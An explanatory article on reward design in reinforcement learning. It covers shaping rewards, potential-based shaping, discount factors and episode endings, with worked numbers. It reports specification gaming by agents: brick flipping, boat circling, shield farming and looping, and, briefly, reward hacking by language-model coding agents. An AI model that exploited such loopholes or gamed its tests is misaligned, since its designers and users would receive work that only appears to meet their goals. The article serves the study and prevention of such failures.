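# Reward specification: how the timing and breadth of rewards create loopholes in learned policies

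## Rewards, policies and loopholes in a brick-stacking task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A designer writes a rule that assigns rewards to events but doesn't show the program how to do the task. Training then makes the actions that earned more reward more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go and poker, and developers now use it to train language models in mathematics and coding.

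The true objective is the outcome the designer wants. The learner receives only a proxy reward, which is the rule as written, and where the two differ, it follows the proxy. Much depends on when the reward arrives and how broadly it defines success. A 2017 robotics study had trouble with both, and it is also the source of most of the terms used here.

### The task and its rewards

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and put it on top of another. The arm has six joints and a three-fingered gripper. At each 50-millisecond step, the learner receives the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the two bricks, then sets a new speed for every joint. The simulator computes the resulting motion, and the learner receives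 a number as its reward for that step.

An episode is one run of the task. It starts with the arm in a random position and both bricks on the table, and ends after 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, θ.

Training aims at the sum of rewards over the episode, called the return, and not at the reward of any single step. Popov and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

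$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the arm and bricks at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action and $r$ is the reward. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many episodes, since no two start alike. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps late counts for about 0.37.

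The obvious reward for this task is 1 for every step in which the bricks are stacked and 0 for every other step. This is called a sparse reward because the learner gets it only for completing the task. When Popov and colleagues tried it from the ordinary starting position, the arm learned nothing. An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random, which almost never results in picking up a brick and setting it down in the right place. Every episode earned a total reward of zero, so training could not distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

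They therefore added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for progress:

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick in place on the second | 1.0 |

At each step the arm earns only the reward for the furthest stage it has reached, and it earns that reward again at the next step if nothing changes. An arm that could lift the brick immediately and hold it for the whole episode would collect 150 × 0.25 = 37.5. Popov and colleagues treat an average return above 100 as the sign that a policy stacks robustly.

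The arm slowly learned to grasp when it received a reward for grasping as well as the one for stacking. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still learned nothing beyond grasping. The arm learned the full task from the ordinary starting state only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the first brick and then, from 0.25 to 0.5, as the held brick approached its place on the second. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

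### Holding the brick

Popov and colleagues encountered several failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it. They attribute this to the grasping reward stopping before the stacking reward began, which left the steps in between unrewarded.

The paper gives no figures for that stretch, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 20 steps remain and the arm is holding the brick. If it holds on until the end, it earns 0.25 × 20 = 5. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for 5 steps, then 1 for each of the remaining 15 steps if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a probability $p$ of success and no discounting, the attempt is worth $15p$ on average, which is less than 5 whenever $p$ is below one third.

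A learner that has just discovered how to grip a brick will succeed at stacking far less often than that. Its stacking attempts therefore lower its return, and training makes them rarer. The arm then gets no practice at stacking, so $p$ doesn't change.

Whether the arm should attempt a stack depends heavily on how many steps are left, even though the definition of a stack stays the same. With 100 steps left, holding earns 25 and an attempt earns $95p$ on average, so attempting is better once the arm succeeds about 26% of the time. With 8 steps left, the break-even success rate is two thirds. With 6 left, holding earns 1.5 and even a perfect stack earns only 1. Continuing the grasping reward through the 5 empty steps helps only a little. With 20 steps left, it makes the attempt worth $1.25 + 15p$, which lowers the break-even rate from one third to one quarter. Quadrupling the stacking reward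 instead lowers it to one twelfth. Either change reduces the problem, but the designer has to guess how often early attempts will succeed.

### Flipping the brick

In another failure, the arm turned the brick over. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height above the table, because the designers reasoned that the brick could only be high enough to earn it if the arm was holding it. But they had measured the height at what they call "the wrong reference point on the brick", and flipping the brick raised that point far enough to collect the reward.

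Retellings differ slightly from the paper. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind blog post, describe a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm is not touching the brick. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, had already named the bottom face, and also describes a reward based on the brick's height. Popov and colleagues don't specify the face, and their published grasping reward is a fixed amount for passing a threshold. A flip is enough to earn that fixed amount, but if the reward grew with height, the arm would do better by also lifting the upturned brick.

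The cause is the same in either version. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a high bottom face is not enough to describe a stacked brick. A fuller description would add that the top face is above the bottom face, and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. If the specification omits one such condition, they write, it becomes "too broad and potentially easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution".

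The two failures illustrate two choices in reward design. **Timing** is the choice of which steps in an episode carry reward, which determines how long the learner goes without any. The arm that held its brick failed because of the gap in rewards before the stack, not because of any disagreement over what a stack was. **Breadth** is the choice of which attempts count as success. A definition is too broad if it accepts attempts the designer would reject, and too narrow if it rejects attempts the designer would welcome. The height test was too broad because it accepted a flip. A reward for conventional play would have been too narrow for the program AlphaGo, because it would have rejected Move 37, the unorthodox move that surprised Go experts in 2016.

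The timing and breadth of rewards affect each other. Under the sparse reward, a flipped brick earns nothing. Flipping became worth learning only because the designers chose to reward progress. Such a reward needs its own definition of progress, which can be too broad even when the definition of the final goal is sound.

Nine years later, rewards for stacking tasks can still be too broad. *CriticHack* (2026) examines rewards that a learned model assigns from images, so that nobody has to choose a reference point by hand. It found that in one arrangement of blocks, training on such a reward increased the number of stacks made with the wrong object. The reward gave credit for moving an object that the instruction had not named. A repaired reward, which scored a new image of the scene after a reset, ended the wrong-object stacks in all three training runs and raised success from 19% to 82%. A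 simpler repair, which gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on a companion task with drawers. It was too narrow for that task because successful attempts also nudge the neighbouring drawers.

In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents learned block stacking and other tasks on a real two-armed robot, mostly by writing and revising their own control programs. An outside evaluator judged each attempt from images taken before and after it, and in the final tests a human operator confirmed the verdict. Success rates during practice still overstated how well the agents did on scenes that people had set up.

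### Loopholes and failures to learn

A loophole is a behaviour that earns more proxy reward than another behaviour the designer prefers. For example, when the arm has 20 steps left and a one-in-five chance of stacking, holding earns 5 and trying to stack earns 3, but the designer would rather it tried. A later formal definition of a "hackable" reward uses the same kind of comparison.

A flip and a proper lift both earn 0.25 a step, but the flip is easier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a flip takes 10 steps and works nine times in ten, while a proper lift takes 40 steps and works half the time. Over a 150-step episode, the flip earns 31.5 on average and the lift earns 13.75.

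Neither holding nor flipping the brick earns more than stacking it reliably early in the episode. An arm that has the brick in place by step 50 earns at least 100 from the remaining steps alone. A designer could therefore confirm that the best possible policy is the intended one and still end up with an arm that holds the brick instead of stacking it. This can happen because the reward misranks the behaviours that a half-trained learner can manage, and the learner can choose only from those.

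Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is learning to use a loophole. Dharna and colleagues define it as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". They separate flaws in the reward from gaps in the training environment, such as simulator bugs, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for such behaviour, not the learning algorithm, which has done its job well if it finds the flip.

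A failure to learn differs from reward hacking because the intended behaviour would earn the most reward, but the learner doesn't find it. Irpan, a robotics researcher writing about the algorithms of 2018, thought this was much more common and called reward hacking the exception. One of Irpan's examples is a simulated two-legged runner rewarded for its forward speed. In one training run it ended up travelling on its back, although running would have earned more. Irpan guessed that it first learned to fall forward, then to turn the fall into a flip, and that by then wriggling ahead was easier to discover than getting up and running.

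A failure to find the intended behaviour can look identical to a loophole in the reward, since in both cases the robot keeps doing something silly. One can tell them apart by working out how much reward the intended behaviour would earn. If it would earn more than the observed behaviour, the learner has failed to find it. If it would earn less, the reward has a loophole, and further training will reinforce the unwanted behaviour.

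Popov and colleagues in effect tested this by keeping the sparse reward that had taught the arm nothing and changing where episodes began. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper made no difference. But when episodes began at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, the arm learned to stack within a million steps in every training run. For these runs they also shortened the training episodes to 50 steps, though they still tested the arm over the full 150. The reward was the same in the failed and successful runs, so the arm must have failed because it had no chance of reaching the reward, not because of how the reward ranked behaviours.

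The arm that holds its brick belongs partly to each category. While it succeeds at stacking only one time in five, holding the brick earns more than trying to stack it. If it could succeed nine times in ten, an attempt would be worth 13.5 against 5 for holding, and an arm that went on holding would merely be stuck. The reward for holding keeps the arm from getting the practice that would make stacking the better choice.

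### Why a stronger learner can do worse

A better algorithm is a sensible remedy for a failure to learn, but it may do harm when the reward has a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm misses it and, despite the flawed reward, learns something closer to what the designer intended.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of different sizes on deliberately flawed rewards. In one simulation, the policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which scores better because the other cars keep their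 speed. In a made-up example, if twenty cars travel at 30 metres per second while one stands still, the average is 28.6, but if the car merges and all twenty-one slow to 27, the average is 27. The stopped car never finishes its commute, but the proxy does not measure commute time.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings and found that the true objective suffered under five of them. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so a designer watching smaller networks would have had little warning. In one of the other four cases, the Atari game *Riverraid*, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The true objective, the game score, did not suffer, because larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more.

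Recent evidence from language models is also mixed. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, nearly all models did well on the visible tests. They did worse on hidden tests of the same specification, but the gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never closed entirely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds substantially more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which had additional reinforcement learning.

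These results are compatible because "stronger" means different things in them. *SpecBench* ranks models by their score on a general knowledge exam, and a model with more knowledge may be better at working out what a test is for. The DeepSeek comparison is about training against a reward, and the larger networks in the traffic simulation were also better at exploiting their reward. However, the DeepSeek comparison covers only one pair of models and does not by itself establish which part of the extra training was responsible.

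## Rewarding progress along the way

To win the computer game NetHack, a player has to descend through more than 50 randomly generated dungeon levels, take the Amulet of Yendor and climb back to the surface. Players call this Ascension. A program can easily detect it, so a sparse reward for Ascension would match the true objective. But Dharna and colleagues point out that this reward would be useless for training, because Ascension is so rare that the learner would almost never receive it.

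Researchers therefore usually train NetHack agents on the game's own score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for this, recommends the score as the best task for comparing methods but doubts that it is enough to produce an agent that wins. Agents did learn something from the score, and those playing the monk character reached dungeon level 5.4 on average and level 11 in the deepest run. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language-model agents, also rewards each change in score, but it reports a separate measure of progress because a rising score doesn't always bring the player closer to winning.

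Rewards for progress create a loophole when the learner can earn them again without making further progress. The robot arm that held its brick exploited such a loophole, and other agents have found more elaborate ways to collect the same reward repeatedly.

### Circling, farming and camping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On a circle with a 30-metre radius, a rider gets 60 metres closer to a distant goal during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other half. Since riding away carried no penalty, the agent gained reward on every lap without getting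 any closer to the goal overall.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI used the points as the reward. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. This was a loophole rather than a failure to learn, because completing the course normally could not have earned as much. Dharna and colleagues add that the layout mattered as much as the scoring rule. Without the lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever.

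The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate learner controlling each unit. Its designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields, but units of the Protoss race regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the policies passed up chances to kill these units, let the shields recover and then damaged them again. In a made-up example where each point of damage earns one point of reward, immediately killing an enemy with 50 points of health and 50 of shield earns 100. Stripping its shield ten times first earns 500, and the learners can still kill it afterwards.

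The NetHack case is less clear. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters instead of descending, but people had programmed at least some of this behaviour. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) mentions entrants who deliberately restricted their agents to the top levels. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the top performers were all hand-written programs, and the winner, AutoAscend, was programmed to stay on the first level until its character reached experience level 8. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found that AutoAscend descended quickly in some games, while in others it spent a very large number of turns on level 1 and avoided going deeper before the game ended.

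Staying near the surface to gain strength is also a known tactic among human players, so some camping may have been sensible preparation, but it did not lead to Ascension. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, which the competition report places only just above beginner level. The case is good evidence that the score encouraged camping, since the programmers were also trying to maximise it, but weaker evidence about how reinforcement learning responds to such a score.

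### One bonus at two discount factors

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short row of positions. An agent starts at position 1 and can move forward to positions 2, 3 and 4. A final step from position 4 reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the three forward moves before the goal step, so each now gives −1 + 3 = 2. Backward moves still give −1.

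One move forward and one move back leave the agent where it started, with a profit of 1. Without discounting, enough of these laps would outweigh any finite reward at the goal. With a discount factor γ, going back and forth forever is worth

$$2 - \gamma + 2\gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

while going straight to the goal is worth $2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^3$.

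| Discount factor | Back and forth forever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 51 | about 103 |
| 0.999 | about 501 | about 106 |

The same reward is safe with a discount factor of 0.99 but exploitable with a discount factor of 0.999. The agent that moves back and forth earns about half a point per step, and the higher discount factor gives weight to roughly a thousand steps instead of a hundred. The value of reaching the goal hardly changes because the goal is only four moves away. The two strategies break even at a discount factor just above 0.995.

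A designer could test this reward at a discount factor of 0.99, see the agent reach the goal, and then raise the discount factor so that the agent plans further ahead. That would open the loophole without any change to the reward. Raising the goal's reward to 1,000 would only raise the discount factor at which the loophole opens. At 0.9999, going back and forth is worth about 5,001.

### Charging for lost progress

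In each lap the agent keeps the 3 points for moving forward when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to take them back. The designer assigns a number to every state, called its potential and written Φ(s), which is normally higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner then receives the shaping reward

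$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward for the task. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move against some forces depends on the start and end points but not on the path between them.

The proof that the formula is sufficient takes a few lines. Suppose an agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on up to $s_T$. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

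$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that comes from the next one. Every later potential cancels in the same way except the last, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In a run that never ends, with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

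This applies to bad policies as well as good ones, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. If the brick-stacking arm's extra rewards had taken this form, with a potential of zero at the end of the episode, the arm could never have earned more by holding the brick than by trying to stack it.

Klassen redoes the example with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for positions 1 to 4. With discounting and a potential of 0 at the goal, moving from position 1 to position 2 gives a reward of −1 + 3γ, and moving back gives −1 − 3 = −4. The move back comes one step later, so its penalty of 3 is discounted to 3γ and exactly cancels the bonus, leaving only the −1 for each move. Going back and forth forever now has a total discounted reward of −100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and −1,000 at 0.999. The totals for going to the goal are about 94 and 97.

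The same method would close the bicycle and shield loopholes. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, the learner loses the reward it gained by riding closer when it rides away. If the potential in StarCraft is minus the sum of the enemy's remaining health and shields, the learners lose reward for every point of shield that grows back.

In *Shaping*, a lecture on the theorem, Parr (2024) suggests checking whether the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero when there is no discounting. Parr's example of a reward that fails is a bonus for a soccer robot each time it gets the ball. The robot may vibrate against the ball to keep touching it and never try to score. Parr also says that designers sometimes leave out the γ and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This breaks the exact cancellation but does little damage in the row of positions. The bonus is 3 and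 the later charge is worth 3γ, so endless laps gain only 3/(1 + γ), or about 1.5, before the cost of moving.

### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing about which actions lead to which states. For any added reward without this form, there is some environment in which adding it makes a worse policy look best, but that environment may not be the designer's own. For example, the bonus of 3 for moving forward does not have the potential form, yet at a discount factor of 0.99 it left the best policy unchanged.

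This half of the theorem holds even when designers know something about their environment, as they usually do. The designer of a grid-based maze, for example, knows that the agent can't jump from one corner to the other, even if the positions of the walls are uncertain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that, even with such knowledge, the potential form is the only added reward that is safe in every environment the designer still considers possible. The proof requires that, where two different next states are possible, the agent could have separate actions leading to them.

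In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that other safe additions exist for any non-trivial environment, if the designer knows that environment completely. Their method estimates how much task reward each action will eventually bring, then changes a bonus only where the bonus would alter which action is best. In practice this protection depends on the quality of the learner's estimates, whereas the telescoping sum holds for any potential the designer picks.

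### Potential left over at the end

The proof relied on $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinking to zero, which need not happen when an episode ends after finitely many steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can reverse which choice is best. Suppose an agent can enter one of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the state before them has a potential of 0, the agent receives 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes practically every discount factor in use.

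Grześ had earlier proposed paying no shaping reward on the last move. That fails because the same difference in potential can occur one move earlier. The fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last move cancels everything the agent has gained from shaping. If a designer stops episodes after a fixed number of steps, the rule applies to whichever state the agent is in at that point. The same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

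Some designers leave the potential in place at a time limit and accept a small error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), for navigation tasks with a limit of 324 steps. With their discount factor of 0.99, the error is at most 4% of the largest potential. At 0.999 it would be up to 72%, so the shortcut is safe only when the time limit is long compared with the discount horizon.

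The ending also explains why NetHack's score distorts the task. Rewarding each change in score is already rewarding a difference in potential, with the score as the potential. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score, and nothing subtracts it when the game ends. To keep Ascension as the objective, a designer would have to reward it separately and subtract the accumulated score at the end. The learner would still get feedback along the way, but dying with a high score would bring no more total reward than dying with a low one.

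### Preserving the best policy without helping the learner find it

A potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make it easier or harder to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why for Q-learning, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each predicting the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move it compares the old estimate with what happened, and corrects it by a fraction of the error:

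$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward. A second learner does not, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry in its table. For the first learner, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. For the second, the larger estimate for the next state adds γΦ(s′) and the larger old estimate subtracts Φ(s). The errors are equal, so the two tables change by the same amounts and continue to differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a given state, and nearly all learners choose by comparing actions, so the two behave identically.

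Potential-based shaping therefore works like an initial guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is the return that the best policy would earn from that state, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task. Klassen describes a rough substitute that Ng and colleagues used in a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential. A bad guess can slow learning severely. Wiewiora cites earlier results in which a learner whose initial estimates are too low may take exponentially longer to first find the goal as the problem grows.

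Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice matters for neural networks. Their agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner and sees only a small area around itself. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. They compared the goal reward alone with three versions that each added another reward, using ten training runs per version. The first addition used the straight-line distance to the goal as its potential, and the second used the length of the shortest walkable path. The third was a naive bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer in a straight line but never penalized it for moving away, much like the bicycle's reward.

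| Reward in the lava task | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early training episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Naive bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

The naive bonus also failed in all ten runs of a second task, which had a wall in place of the lava. Shuttling between two neighbouring squares forever has a calculated value of about 2.0, while the task reward for reaching the goal is never more than 1. The trained agents looped in almost every episode. Few died in the lava, presumably because they were not trying to cross it.

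The straight-line potential used the same measure of distance and had the theorem's guarantee, but it didn't detectably improve on the plain reward. Most failures under the plain reward came from never finding the gap, and a straight line to the goal usually points at the lava. The shortest path runs through the gap, and the potential based on it did better than the plain reward. This advantage was only just statistically significant in these runs (p = 0.0499), but it was clearer when the agent had a smaller field of view (p = 0.007).

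The early deaths are a side effect of the zero-potential rule that Grześ proposed. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0 too. Halfway along, a step into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the lava is never the best choice. But an untrained agent has not yet learned that reaching the goal earns more, so it follows the immediate reward into the lava. This slows training somewhat in a simulator, but it could destroy a physical robot.

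When the agent had the smaller field of view in the wall task, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten with the plain reward did. The formula gives a small reward for standing still in a state with negative potential, because γΦ(s) is slightly closer to zero than Φ(s). In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.5 to 2.8 points before discounting, while those that reached the goal collected about 2.1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the reward for standing still caused the failures, so they raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at the end, which penalized standing still. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

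The difficulty also arises beyond small grids. Forbes and colleagues studied *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where agents often receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They tested three existing methods for preventing such a bonus from changing the best policy. One subtracts the whole accumulated bonus at the last step of an episode. All three preserved the best policy in theory, but none outperformed an agent trained with the unmodified bonus.

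The original theorem also does not cover many current systems, because it assumes a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys methods that revise their extra rewards during training as the learner's estimates improve or as situations become familiar. The guarantee holds for these methods, and for systems that rescale rewards or reuse old experience, only under further conditions.

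### Paying for each milestone once

Another repair is to reward each piece of progress only the first time. If the agent in the row of positions earns 3 on its first visit to each of positions 2, 3 and 4, going back and forth earns 3 once and loses 1 on every move. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth −97, while going straight to the goal is still worth 103.

An ordinary reward rule can't reward only new progress, because it depends only on the current state and action. A boat hitting a target for the tenth time may be in the same position, at the same speed, as on its first hit. To reward the first hit but not the tenth, the rule needs a record of what has already happened. In StarCraft, it would need a record of the lowest level each enemy's health and shields had reached, and would reward only damage below that level.

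*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to write such rules. A reward machine is a finite state machine, with a fixed list of internal states and rules for moving between them. For a race with three gates, the machine could have four states, one for each number of gates passed so far, from zero to three. Passing the next gate in order moves the machine to the next state and gives a reward. Passing an old gate again does neither, so a boat circling in a lagoon would soon stop getting rewards.

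The machine needs more memory if the boat can pass the gates in any order. Ten gates in a fixed order require 11 states, but ten gates in any order require 1,024, one for each combination of passed and unpassed gates. The learner also needs to know the machine's state. Otherwise, when the boat is between two gates, the learner can't tell which one still earns a reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the learner access to the machine's rules. It can then work out what the same movement would have earned at other stages of the task, and so learn about several stages from one experience. They report faster learning and better final policies across several kinds of task.

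Rewarding a milestone only once limits how much the agent can gain from it, but the reward can still change the best route. Suppose a side room next to position 2 contains a milestone worth 3, and visiting it takes one move in and one move out. The visit adds 3 to the agent's reward, but the two moves subtract 2 and delay the goal by two steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the delay makes the detour a net loss. At 0.999, the agent gains by taking it, even though the room doesn't help with the task. Combining the two repairs removes this incentive. In another of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent has to collect numbered flags in order. The state includes the number of flags collected so far, and the potential rises with that number. The agent gets a reward for each new flag, but because the rewards have the potential form, they cannot make an unnecessary detour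 worthwhile.

A once-only reward also needs a rule for deciding whether two events are the same. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for each new screen. The program stored earlier screens and gave no reward for one that closely matched any of them. The agent left the first room quickly, then stayed in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept producing screens that the program counted as new. After Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

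## When an episode ends

In the row of positions, reaching the goal also ended the episode, so the agent could collect no more bonuses. At a high discount factor, the bonuses it gave up were worth more than the goal. Any rule for ending episodes works partly as a reward, because ending an episode cancels any rewards or penalties the agent would have received afterwards.

The standard mathematics treats the end of an episode as entry into a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Ending the episode is therefore better than continuing if each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and worse if each gives +1.

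### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. If all episodes last $T$ steps and there is no discounting, every policy's return changes by $cT$ and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can influence episode length, each policy's return changes by $c$ times its own average episode length. A positive $c$ then favours longer episodes, and a negative $c$ favours shorter ones.

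In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that for a constant shift in reward to be harmless, all possible trajectories from any given state must have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end meet this condition, but tasks that stop at a goal or a failure generally don't.

In an invented task, the goal is 10 steps away and gives a reward of 10. A pit one step away gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode runs to a limit of 1,000 steps.

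| Reward added per step | Walk straight to the goal | Step into the pit | Stay alive to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | −7 | −2,000 |
| −1 | 0 | −6 | −1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| +1 | 20 | −4 | 1,000 |

With a penalty of 1 per step, walking to the goal is best. With a penalty of 2, jumping into the pit is better because it avoids nine further steps. If $c$ now stands for the penalty per step, the two are equal when $10 - 10c = -5 - c$, which gives $c = 5/3$. With a bonus of 1 per step, staying alive for 1,000 steps beats both, as it does with any bonus above about 0.01.

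A step cost that works from one starting point can fail from another. At a cost of 1, an agent that starts 20 steps from the goal earns −10 by walking there and −6 by using the pit. A half-trained agent can have the same problem if it starts 10 steps away but wanders for 40 steps before it arrives. It earns −30, so the pit looks better, even though the best policy is still to walk to the goal. Like the arm that held its brick, this agent may stop practising the behaviour that would eventually earn more.

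Knox recommends a reward of −1 per step until the goal for tasks where speed is the objective. The return is then minus the number of steps, so maximising it minimises the average time to the goal. This works when only reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose falling into a pit also ends it, and there is a pit next to every starting point. If the goal gives a reward of 10 and is up to 100 steps away, the pit's penalty would have to exceed 89 for the agent to always prefer the goal.

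The designer could also cancel the constant's effect on episode length by adding it for the steps that an early ending cuts off. With a bonus of 1 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that reaches the goal after 10 steps would receive another 990 on arrival. Its total would be 1,010, compared with 1,000 for staying alive and 995 for the pit, which is the same ranking as with no bonus. But this also removes any reward for speed, so it suits tasks where the time taken doesn't matter.

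### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

A survival bonus can enter a reward without anyone choosing it. In adversarial imitation learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert instead of a reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. It outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, and the learner earns reward when $D$ indicates that its action resembles the expert's.

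*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of formula for converting $D$ into a reward matters. One common formula, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it rewards the learner for staying in the episode. Another, $\log D$, is never positive, so it penalizes the learner for staying. Both effects occur regardless of what the expert was doing.

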